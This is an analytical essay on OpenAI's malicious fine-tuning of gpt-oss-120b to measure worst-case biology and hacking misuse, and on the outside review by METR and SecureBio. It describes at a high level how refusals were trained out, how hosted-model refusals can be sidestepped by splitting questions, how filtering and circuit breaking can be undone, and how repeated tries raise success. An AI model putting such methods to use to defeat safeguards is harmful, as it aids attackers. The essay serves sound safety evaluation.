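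OpenAI took similar precautions in its biology tests. It blocked relevant sites, including one that hosts laboratory protocols. On two of the tests, it also ran an automated check of the model's browsing for signs of cheating, and staff reviewed everything the check flagged. For a new test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online.

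Blocking websites may also remove information that a real attacker could use, such as a page that explains a general technique but also includes a solution. This could lower the scores slightly. Leaving the sites open would have been a larger error, because an attacker won't find a published solution for a real target.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not run malicious fine-tuning (MFT) for AI self-improvement, the third field in the Preparedness Framework. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss was not close to High in that field, and that they thought a limited amount of extra training was unlikely to raise the relevant abilities much. The original training had already included many software engineering and research tasks, so they expected little hidden ability to remain. They did not test this by doing the extra training, although OpenAI ran its self-improvement tests on the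 released model. Their reasoning is plausible, because High in this field requires engineer-level ability, which is far beyond a model that fits on one processor.

The researchers altered only gpt-oss-120b, because it was the more capable of the two models. By the same logic, gpt-oss-20b should be less dangerous, but more people have hardware that can run and retrain it.

They altered a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved shortly before training ended, rather than the version OpenAI published. They say its capabilities were similar to those of the final model. The model card uses the release version, so the numbers in the two documents are not exactly comparable. On one biology test, for instance, the fine-tuned model scored a point higher than o3 in the paper but lower than o3 in the model card. The different versions may explain this, but random variation between test runs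 could also produce a gap of that size.

The tests used a checkpoint from before the last stage of training, so they would have missed any dangerous ability that stage added. Nothing in either document suggests that it added one. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison exactly, because OpenAI has kept the altered models private.

### Why OpenAI published the method

A paper on how to make a model more dangerous could help someone do it, so Wallace and colleagues share only high-level details, such as their use of reinforcement learning with browsing, and did not release the weights of the altered models. They judge that the benefits of openness about the process outweigh the remaining concern. They also hope the paper will guide other developers who plan to publish weights and encourage research on measuring and reducing the harm from such releases.

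Their judgement about refusals seems reasonable, given how many altered models were already in circulation. The drawback is that readers cannot check much of the work. The paper names the kinds of data but omits most of what another laboratory would need to reproduce the training. METR saw more, including a detailed description of the training data and records of the altered o4-mini's attempts at the tests. However, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published review.

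The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, with a notable change to its abstract. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues had written that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the conference version, they write instead that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Other researchers can assess the new claim against the evidence, but only OpenAI can confirm what influenced its decision. They may have made the change simply to suit an academic audience.

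### The limits the researchers admit

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training may not have brought out all of gpt-oss's abilities. Their dataset was relatively small and did not cover all the necessary skills, because experts have to select such material carefully. In cybersecurity, for example, they had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of real zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the maker.

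The tools around the model were also simple. It worked alone, with a terminal or a browser. Other researchers have found that a model can perform better in a system that tracks progress and divides a task among several copies of it. Specialised software or a combination of different models might also have improved the results. An attacker could add such tools later without retraining the model.

The third limit is that the researchers did not try training the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. OpenAI had also roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. The researchers concede that training on the missing documents might achieve more than reinforcement learning did, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

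To see how much the filtering had mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, which had not had its biology data reduced in the same way, and compared it with gpt-oss. The two models performed similarly on general and biology tests. The researchers conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect, which may mean that an attacker would not gain much quickly by putting the material back.

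This evidence is indirect because it compares two models that may have differed in other ways, and it concerns a reduction in general biology data more than the removal of specific dangerous documents. The effect could be small on broad tests but larger on a narrow subject that those tests barely cover. Training a copy of gpt-oss on the filtered-out material would have answered the question more directly, and OpenAI was better placed than any outsider to do this because it knew what it had removed.

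All three limits mean that the tests could have underestimated what a hostile user might achieve. But OpenAI's training system was strong, which may have made the tests overestimate what attackers could do, at least in 2025. The researchers therefore simulated a capable and well-funded attacker, but they did not establish the most that anyone could ever do with the weights.

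## What the altered models could do in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI compared its altered copies of gpt-oss-120b with human experts, where it had recruited any, and with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below High. If a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, OpenAI could reason that gpt-oss was below High too. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only copy of o3 as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful question into parts that look safe. They used the ordinary version for the cybersecurity tests because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

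This reasoning leaves less room for error in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI's hosted models were already close to the High threshold in biology before ChatGPT agent, so a model slightly worse than o3 would be close to it too. Wallace and colleagues describe both o3 and ChatGPT agent as well below High in cybersecurity.

### Five biology tests

The table shows how the copy of gpt-oss with both anti-refusal and biology training did on the five biology tests that OpenAI ran itself. An 80th-percentile expert scored higher than about four in five of the experts tested.

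| Test | Questions | Human baseline | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | Not given | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not given | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point above in the paper, below in the model card |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 42% (median), 54% (upper baseline) | Below both | Below |
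| TroubleshootingBench | 52 procedures, three questions each | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 40% (average) | Above | Below |

The altered model beat experts, or at least most individual experts, on the tests of knowledge about threats and viruses. It fell short on the two tests in which it had to explain in its own words why a laboratory procedure had failed.

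### Knowledge about threats

The long-form questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and detailed marking schemes. A version of OpenAI's o1-preview model without its safety measures graded the answers, and OpenAI checked its marks against those of a trusted biosecurity expert. The score started at about 0% because the model constantly refused to answer, and rose past the expert baseline of about 20% during the malicious fine-tuning.

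Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. On this test, the end of refusals must account for much of the rise.

The low human baseline may partly reflect the marking scheme, which gives credit for each relevant point in an answer. A language model can write a long answer that touches on nearly everything, while an expert who writes a shorter one may lose marks without knowing less. OpenAI also notes in the model card that all the helpful-only versions of gpt-oss, and all the competing models it tested, seemed able to assemble information on all five stages. The test therefore does little to show which of these models is more dangerous.

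The tacit knowledge test is multiple choice and covers the same five stages, but it asks about know-how that rarely appears in print. To answer some questions, a person would have to track down a paper's author or know people in the field. Others concern faults that only someone who had tried the procedure would recognise. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific never published the questions, so they can't have been in the model's training data.

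OpenAI gives two human baselines for this test. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63%, and all the models did better than that. The consensus baseline, which uses the most common expert answer to each question, is 80%, and no model reached it. The altered gpt-oss therefore did better than most individual specialists with a doctorate and a year of laboratory work, but worse than a group of them voting together.

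It would be surprising if a model with no laboratory experience had more hands-on knowledge than most people who have worked in a lab. The multiple-choice format of OpenAI's test may partly explain the model's score. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a different biology test with four options per question, where random guessing would score 25%. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's test has the same flaw. But multiple choice lets a model rule out implausible options, while someone troubleshooting a failed experiment has no list of possible causes to choose from.

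The paper and the model card differ on whether o3 did better here, but the paper's one-point gap is too small to matter for the safety judgement.

Having several copies of the model vote did not raise the score. If the model had picked the right option 60% of the time on every question, a vote among enough copies would almost always have been right. The unchanged score suggests that gpt-oss reliably answered some questions correctly and got others wrong in much the same way each time, so an attacker could not correct those errors by running the model more often.

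### Debugging laboratory procedures

ProtocolQA began as a set of multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question describes a common published laboratory procedure with a serious error and the result of following it. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into short-answer ones, which makes them harder and more realistic. It gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, whose median score was 42%.

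All the models scored below that median, including o3, which scored highest. The altered gpt-oss remained below it even after OpenAI added training data made specifically for this skill.

OpenAI calls the upper baseline of 54% the "consensus expert baseline" in the model card, while Wallace and colleagues call it the score of the 80th-percentile expert in the paper. The paper's label seems more likely to be correct, because the consensus on the tacit knowledge test was the most common choice among fixed options, and this test has short written answers instead. Among 19 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the fourth- or fifth-best score. Every model scored below 42%, so the label doesn't affect the result.

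OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that were not online, because a model may have read published ones, or discussions of their pitfalls, during training. Specialists in virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering wrote out more than 100 procedures. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. After other experts reviewed the procedures, OpenAI kept 52.

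The scientists wrote three questions for each procedure. Each question describes a realistic mistake, such as breaking up a tissue sample the wrong way, and the failed outcome. Twelve other experts answered one question per procedure. OpenAI used the experts' 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. No model reached it, though o3 again scored highest.

With only twelve experts, the threshold depends heavily on the scores of three or four people. The model scores are also imprecise. Wallace and colleagues tested the models on the same 52 questions, and a score of 30% on that many questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 points either way. On the 108 questions of ProtocolQA, the interval around a score of 40% is about 9 points either way. The ranking of o3 above the altered gpt-oss is more convincing across several tests than on any one of them.

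### Why the debugging tests mattered most

METR pointed out in its review that scores had passed the baselines in three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. It inferred that ProtocolQA seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would designate a model as High. The model card supports this. OpenAI explains there that the altered model falls short because it does not meet the indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging and because it handles only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on looking at things.

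Debugging also matters apart from scoring. The High threshold in biology concerns help given to novices, and information about how to start an experiment is easier to find than an explanation of why it has just failed. The experts OpenAI consulted about ChatGPT agent thought people without laboratory experience would still lack practical skills. A model that could diagnose a failed experiment from a description would supply some of what they lack.

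But neither debugging test included novices. OpenAI compared the models with people who have doctorates, and a novice could benefit from a model that performs worse than a specialist. A model that correctly identifies, say, a third of the faults may help a beginner a good deal, or its mistakes on the rest may mislead them. Only a study of people working in a laboratory with and without the model could show which, and OpenAI did not report one for gpt-oss.

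The restriction to text is a weaker protection than it appears, because someone with a photograph of a failed experiment could ask another model to describe it and pass the description to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say they did not try combining gpt-oss with other language models.

### Virology and SecureBio's tests

The virology questions came from SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates and tries to reduce the risks of new biotechnologies. In the model card, OpenAI used a set of 350 questions about solving practical problems in work with viruses. All the models beat the human average of 40%, and o3 scored highest. The set was designed for models that can process images, which gpt-oss cannot do.

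In their paper, Wallace and colleagues replaced an earlier test with its newer version, the Virology Capabilities Test. Several of the listed options can be correct at once, which makes guessing harder. Many of the questions include laboratory images, so OpenAI used only the 101 that need none. Human experts average 22% on the full test, but this figure is only a rough guide to the difficulty of the text-only questions.

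The virology test was one of four that OpenAI ran with SecureBio:

- The **Human Pathogen Capabilities Test** covers the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens chosen by experts.
- The **Molecular Biology Capabilities Test** has 200 questions on a broad range of basic laboratory methods.
- The **Virology Capabilities Test** is the 101-question version described above.
- **World-Class Biology** has 70 open questions on expertise that only a small number of specialists have.

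Averaged over the four, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss performed similarly to o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the strongest open model available when SecureBio did its work.

In the model card, OpenAI summarises SecureBio's findings less favourably to gpt-oss, writing that the altered model "remained below our OpenAI o3 models in overall reliability and depth". The two accounts may differ because SecureBio's work for the model card went beyond the four tests. It included long biological design tasks, challenges for AI agents and attempts by human testers to draw out dangerous help. A model could match o3 on questions and still be less dependable over a long task. But if the paper is right that the altered model was not clearly weaker than o3 on the four tests, those results don't fit the argument that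 gpt-oss is below High because it is weaker than o3.

The lead over DeepSeek's R1-0528 is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that the browsing software it used with that model introduced some doubt, and nobody gave the model the malicious fine-tuning that gpt-oss received.

In a later report on pre-release versions of another model, SecureBio used the same tests and found that two hosted models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the pathogen and molecular biology questions. On the questions they did answer, they scored higher than the new model. Scores that count refusals as failures can therefore considerably understate a model's ability. Refusals are still an obstacle to users of a hosted model, but anyone can train them out of gpt-oss, so its helpful-only score is the relevant one.

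### Filtering the training data

OpenAI had tried to make gpt-oss less useful to attackers by filtering and reducing its training data, which included halving several biology datasets. In the comparison with o4-mini, Wallace and colleagues saw no sign that the halving had made a difference.

*Deep Ignorance*, published the same month as gpt-oss, points the other way. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. The models shared an architecture and had 6.9 billion parameters each, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some models but not others.

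O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter removed any document that contained two or more technical terms from a list, and this excluded 8 or 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models scored about as well as chance on a test of knowledge related to biological threats when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on general tests did not drop noticeably. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. The models still lacked most of the knowledge after 10,000 steps. Earlier protections, applied after the main training, had generally failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

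The two results are compatible because OpenAI tested something different from O'Brien and colleagues. A fact that appears in many documents will usually survive when a dataset is halved, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject. They also compared models that differed only in their data. If OpenAI applied the same hazard filter to both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which is plausible because it reused one from GPT-4o, the comparison shows only the effect of the halving. In that case nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the filter achieved. O'Brien and colleagues note that the large developers who mention filtering, including OpenAI, have not published precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they measured success.

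Even thoroughly filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues gave them one. This weakness of filtering is relevant to gpt-oss because OpenAI had trained the altered model to search the web, so it could look up much of what it did not know. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could find dangerous information without the model if it is easy to find with a search tool. That is a fair point about isolated facts, but less so about material that a novice could find and not understand.

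O'Brien and colleagues could make the models resist such passages by adding circuit breaking, a further stage of training that scrambles how a model processes harmful text. None of their defences held when they combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. Their fine-tuning attack was also small, taking about 17 hours on two processors. That would cost a few hundred dollars at most, while OpenAI's hypothetical attacker has a seven-figure budget. In their 2026 paper on open-weight risk, Casper and O'Brien held that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard.

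OpenAI's finding therefore shows that cutting general biology data in half brought no visible safety benefit, not that filtering doesn't work. It also shows that OpenAI had to base its case on what gpt-oss could not do.

### Professional hacking challenges

The main cybersecurity test used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges that OpenAI had kept out of the training. An in-house expert rated the difficulty of each challenge. A solution at this level has to link at least two steps of an attack and can't come straight from a textbook example. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, the share of challenges the model would solve at least once in 12 tries.

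The altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card. Wallace and colleagues report that the training seemed to help slightly, but that the improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. They expected a human professional to solve most of the challenges but had no human scores for comparison. OpenAI could not test the altered model on university-level challenges because it had trained the model on them. On those challenges, o3 scored higher than the original gpt-oss.

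OpenAI therefore described the results as comparable to those of o3 and below High. The 3-point gap would offer little reassurance if o3 had been close to High in cybersecurity, so the argument depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was far below that level.

Malicious fine-tuning improved performance much less in cybersecurity than in biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest this is because most of the gains in biology came from anti-refusal training and browsing, whereas in cybersecurity there were no refusals to remove and browsing hardly helped. According to an automated classifier, the trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time and found something useful on the web only 4% of the time.

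Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools, wasted time on slow commands, or gave up and guessed the flag. It sometimes formatted commands wrongly, ignored hints or abandoned an approach that was working. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks of many kinds, so the researchers were not surprised that training on 264 more puzzles changed little.

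The self-improvement tests suggest that the unaltered model was respectable at software work in general. When OpenAI asked the models to reproduce code changes that its staff had made, the two gpt-oss models scored only two points below o4-mini. On a set of 477 real software faults, all the models it tested performed similarly. Those tasks begin with a clear description of what to change. In a hacking challenge, the model has to search for a weakness without knowing whether it is getting closer, so poor judgement about time does more harm.

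Better software around the model could deal with some of these failures, for instance by enforcing time limits, correcting badly formatted commands or keeping a record of promising leads. For this reason, OpenAI says in the model card that its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds. The experiments show that more training of this kind achieved little, but they do not rule out gpt-oss doing better by other means.

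### Trying again and again

A user with the weights can also simply run the model more often. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* tries fail. When *p* is 5%, at least one of 12 tries succeeds 46% of the time, so a model that fails nearly every try can look fairly capable at pass@12. When *p* is 0.1%, at least one of 367 tries succeeds only 31% of the time.

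Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's scores on the professional challenges and extended it to estimate that the model would need 367 tries to reach 75%. That 75% is the share of challenges solved, and the challenges differ widely in difficulty. For a single task with independent tries, by contrast, a 75% chance of success after 367 tries would correspond to a *p* of about 0.38%.

Suppose, for example, that the model solves half of the challenges 30% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. With 12 tries it solves nearly all of the easier half and almost none of the harder half, for an average of about 50%. With 367 tries the average rises only to about 65%, because the extra tries help only with the harder half. So even with an estimate of 367 tries, the model would solve some challenges in the first few attempts and might never solve others.

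OpenAI allowed for some of this with a second parameter, alpha:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When alpha is below 1, extra tries help less than independent ones would, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If alpha were 0.5, for example, 367 tries would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. Wallace and colleagues do not report the values of *p* and alpha they obtained.

They themselves call the estimate naive, and it has at least two weaknesses. If it rests on the 16 attempts per challenge described in the model card, it extends the curve to more than 20 times the measured range. The formula also assumes that the score approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If gpt-oss cannot solve some challenges at all, the real curve would level off, possibly below 75%.

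The paper is also inconsistent about the target. The text gives 367 tries for 75%, while the caption of the accompanying chart gives hundreds of tries for "our 50% professional human level performance". The paper does not explain where the 50% comes from, and elsewhere the researchers say they have no human baseline for cybersecurity. Either way, the estimate is best read as a rough indication that retrying alone would take hundreds of attempts.

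Needing hundreds of attempts is a small obstacle for an attacker who can fail unnoticed. Retrying also works best when success is obvious, as when an attack gains access to a computer. In biology, a person who receives 12 different explanations of a failed experiment still has to test them in the laboratory to find out which is right.

### Simulated networks

The five simulated computer networks were OpenAI's hardest cybersecurity test. In the most difficult, the model had to break into an online shop and move between several machines, using leaked passwords and a flaw in how the shop's website handled database queries. In the other four, it had to gain higher privileges in a small network, set up a hidden control channel to an isolated machine, steal cloud credentials through a badly written web server, and combine several weaknesses to tamper with shared files.

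No model, including o3, solved any of the five unaided. Wallace and colleagues expected that a cybersecurity professional could solve all of them, and noted that they are simpler than real company systems. They considered a bad score a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own, though a good score would not show that the model was High.

OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation, and a model that fails all 30 could still have a true success rate of up to about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model given 12 tries would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. It is improbable that every model had such a rate on every network, since none of them succeeded on any. But because all the models scored zero, the network results can't show whether the malicious fine-tuning helped or how far gpt-oss was behind o3.

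OpenAI also ran the networks with help, giving the model a rough plan for reaching the goal in one version and part of the code for a solution in another. The two documents disagree about the results, and neither resolves the disagreement. Wallace and colleagues write that all the models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that some succeeded with them. In the model card, OpenAI writes that no model could solve any scenario "unaided or with hints". The documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which could explain a small difference. Wallace and colleagues may also have counted the partial code as a hint.

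This disagreement matters more than the ones about o3's tacit knowledge score or the 54% baseline. The skilled groups that worry Wallace and colleagues most could write the rough plan themselves. If gpt-oss could finish an operation from that plan, it would save them labour even though it could not attack a network alone.

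## The outside review of the tests

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on how it planned to alter and test gpt-oss: the non-profits METR and SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, who has co-written papers on whether language models can exploit flaws in real software. OpenAI described the review in the gpt-oss model card and in a later post. METR published its own account on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the model's release.

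### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI sent the reviewers an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, along with unpublished details of the training data, the method and the software around the model. It also shared test results from a maliciously fine-tuned copy of o4-mini, and METR read transcripts of that model's attempts. The reviewers then had one hour to question the researchers.

METR lists no results for gpt-oss among these materials. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after it had the advice, so the reviewers could improve the experiments beforehand, but METR did not comment on the final scores before the release. METR later checked the changes against the published paper. SecureBio tested the altered gpt-oss in biology, but OpenAI reports no outside tests of the copy it trained for hacking.

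OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (19 November 2025) explains why the company wanted a review instead of independent experiments. Malicious fine-tuning on this scale takes infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have, so outsiders would probably not have found the worst case themselves. That is a good reason for not asking METR to repeat the training, but a weaker one for not letting outsiders test the finished cybersecurity copy, since testing takes much less computing. OpenAI gave outside cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions of GPT-5 without its safeguards.

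### The terms of the review

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the reviewers could recommend only additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The time limit effectively ruled out a laboratory study comparing novices working with and without the model, which would have filled the largest gap in the biology tests.

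OpenAI asked METR whether the reasons behind the High thresholds were clear and whether the evidence came from sound testing, but not whether the reasons were valid. METR also did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of publishing its weights. An earlier version of the guidelines also invited suggestions for reducing harm. METR made one low-priority suggestion, which OpenAI did not adopt.

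OpenAI describes the review in slightly broader terms. It wrote in the model card that it had engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" its method, and in November that their job was "confirmation of the claims". METR confirmed that OpenAI had followed most of its urgent advice, but did not say that gpt-oss was below High.

OpenAI's control over publication visibly affected METR's post in one place. The post originally mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper, in the passage on how OpenAI had responded to METR's request for clear High criteria. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so, and wrote that the approval process had not changed its conclusions. Readers therefore know that the draft and the paper differed in a way METR thought relevant to the thresholds, but they don't know how. OpenAI may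 have removed something informative, or may have added an explanation that METR found insufficient.

In November OpenAI published sample clauses from its contracts with outside assessors. The clauses make the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms confidential, and require assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Neither OpenAI nor METR mentions whether the gpt-oss reviewers were paid.

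### Counting the advice

OpenAI reports in the model card that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. METR writes that OpenAI indicated it had incorporated 9 of the 17, but METR's table adds up to 8.

| Type of advice from METR | Made | Implemented | Urgent | Urgent and implemented |
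|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reducing harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The missing item is probably the request for clear High criteria. OpenAI lists it as implemented, while METR calls it "partially addressed" and does not count it.

There is a larger discrepancy between the two sets of totals. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and 6 of the 12 urgent ones, then SecureBio and Kang made five recommendations between them, six of them urgent, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged overlapping advice from different reviewers, or sorted the items by urgency differently from METR. Neither organisation explains the difference, so "9 of 12" is only a rough measure of how far OpenAI followed the urgent advice.

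OpenAI gives public reasons for declining three recommendations, all urgent. It declined eight others without describing them, although METR says OpenAI privately explained its decisions on METR's advice. According to METR's table, OpenAI followed five of METR's seven suggestions for bringing out the model's abilities through different training and prompting, but only two of its six suggestions for additional tests.

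### What OpenAI changed

The most important changes concerned debugging laboratory procedures, the skill OpenAI's case in biology depended on most. METR recommended further checks on ProtocolQA, the test that uses published procedures. An earlier version had overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on material closer to the test, using the procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. It also added TroubleshootingBench, the test built from procedures that are not online.

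The extra training made the low debugging scores more convincing, since a model that does badly without practice may only need practice.

METR also asked for refusal rates from before and after the fine-tuning, and for a way to tell whether the model failed because it refused or because it lacked the ability. Wallace and colleagues met this request by reporting separate results for the helpful-only copy.

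OpenAI followed some of the advice more loosely. METR asked it to state its assumptions about attackers with few resources, but the attacker in the paper has a seven-figure computing budget. The paper gives little idea of what someone with a few thousand dollars could do beyond removing the model's refusals. METR nevertheless counted the item as implemented. It also asked for charts showing whether more attempts improved the scores in biology and cybersecurity, but the biology chart covers only one test.

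The remaining changes were smaller. OpenAI replaced an outdated virology test, had its own specialists check the training settings, and tried having the model choose among several possible next steps in the hacking challenges. It also specified how it had calculated the expert baselines.

### Three urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined

OpenAI does not say which reviewers made the three urgent recommendations it declined. Those recommendations probably came from SecureBio or Kang, because METR considers all six of its own urgent recommendations at least partly addressed.

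One reviewer wanted OpenAI to use best-of-N on every test, in which the model produces several answers and a selection step picks the best. OpenAI replied that it had already run some such experiments and expected little from repeating them everywhere. Its results support this for the hacking challenges and one multiple-choice biology test, where such methods had achieved little or nothing. But the debugging tests require written answers, and OpenAI reports no such experiment on them. Wallace and colleagues themselves list best-of-N with a language model as judge among the techniques that might have improved performance. Trying it would have been most useful on the tests that kept gpt-oss below the threshold.

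Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI agreed that the test had limits but said it provided a "unique safety signal" and that wider changes to the criteria were outside the scope of this release. Dropping it could have made the assessment stricter, because ProtocolQA was the one test on which o3 had not beaten the experts, and without it OpenAI would have had less reason to call such models below High. TroubleshootingBench, which no model passed either, would have remained. OpenAI had a reasonable case for keeping the criteria stable, since changing them shortly before a release invites suspicion that the company is fitting them to the result.

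The last of the three concerned attackers who use more than one model. An attacker could put most questions to a strong hosted model and use gpt-oss only for those the hosted model refuses. The reviewer suggested scoring hosted models with each refusal counted as zero, then replacing the refusals with gpt-oss's answers to measure how much of the lost score they recovered. OpenAI answered that hosted models rarely refused its test questions, which are mostly harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

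That was probably true of OpenAI's tests, but it is a reason to use different questions. Much of an open model's value to an attacker comes from its doing tasks that hosted models refuse, and an average score on harmless questions does not measure that value. SecureBio later found that hosted models refused a large share of its pathogen and molecular biology questions, so at least some existing tests would have suited the calculation.

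### The unpublished thresholds

METR's main remaining concern is that OpenAI has not published what a model must score to count as High. METR asked for clear criteria, including which expert baselines a model would need to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, and OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

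Pre-registering a threshold means fixing it before the results are known, so that the developer cannot adjust it to suit them. Outsiders benefit only if they can check what the developer wrote down and when. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next, but it acknowledges that this is difficult when new tests are introduced. As a compromise, it suggests that developers regularly share updated thresholds with the public or with reviewers before running any test that uses them.

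OpenAI's first reply is consistent with its own policy, as METR accepts. Under the Preparedness Framework, test results inform the decision, but so does "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is reasonable because the tests contain few questions and only approximate the danger. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that its biology assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions". A company that relied only on a fixed score could clear a dangerous model because it fell one point short. Judgement can also make a company more cautious, as when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

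The reply does not answer METR's question, because OpenAI could publish the indicative thresholds for its automated tests and still let the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) overrule them. The paper by Wallace and colleagues also uses the phrase about a holistic process, but for a different decision, which concerns the overall risk of releasing gpt-oss. Safeguards belong in that decision, but the Framework defines High by what a model can do, and the SAG considers safeguards separately.

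Scores also matter more when the finding is that a model is not High, as it was for gpt-oss. The Framework allows the SAG to reach that conclusion with no further work if scores on the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds. For gpt-oss, OpenAI relied on low scores in protocol debugging, but a reader can compare these with a threshold only on TroubleshootingBench, where the threshold is 36.4%. OpenAI does not say whether either of its two expert baselines for ProtocolQA is a threshold.

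It is also unclear how OpenAI combines the test results. It may require a model to pass every test before rating it High, so that one weak skill would keep it below. It cannot have required a simple majority with expert baselines as the thresholds, because o3 had beaten the experts on three of the four tests and OpenAI still judged it below High. The model card describes ProtocolQA as "a required component of the assessment", which could mean that a model must pass it or only that staff must run it.

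OpenAI's secrecy about its thresholds is hard to justify on safety grounds. The Framework allows OpenAI to redact its findings to protect safety or intellectual property, but knowing a threshold would not help anyone build a weapon, and OpenAI published one for TroubleshootingBench. Confidentiality also does not explain why OpenAI withheld the thresholds from METR, which had signed a non-disclosure agreement and had already seen a detailed description of the dangerous training data. There may be a commercial or legal reason, but METR reports none.

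The secrecy may have made little difference for gpt-oss. The altered model generally scored lower than o3, so if OpenAI applied the same thresholds to both, thresholds that put o3 below High would almost certainly have put the altered model below it too. The secrecy matters more for o3, because OpenAI's case for gpt-oss depends on having judged o3 correctly, and outsiders can't check how close o3 came to the High threshold.

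In the November post, OpenAI wrote that it had addressed the "decision-relevant gaps" the reviewers identified. Four weeks earlier, METR had reported that the thresholds were still an open concern.

### Whether OpenAI has published them since

OpenAI does not appear to have published a full set of thresholds since the review. The Preparedness Framework omits them, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the Framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

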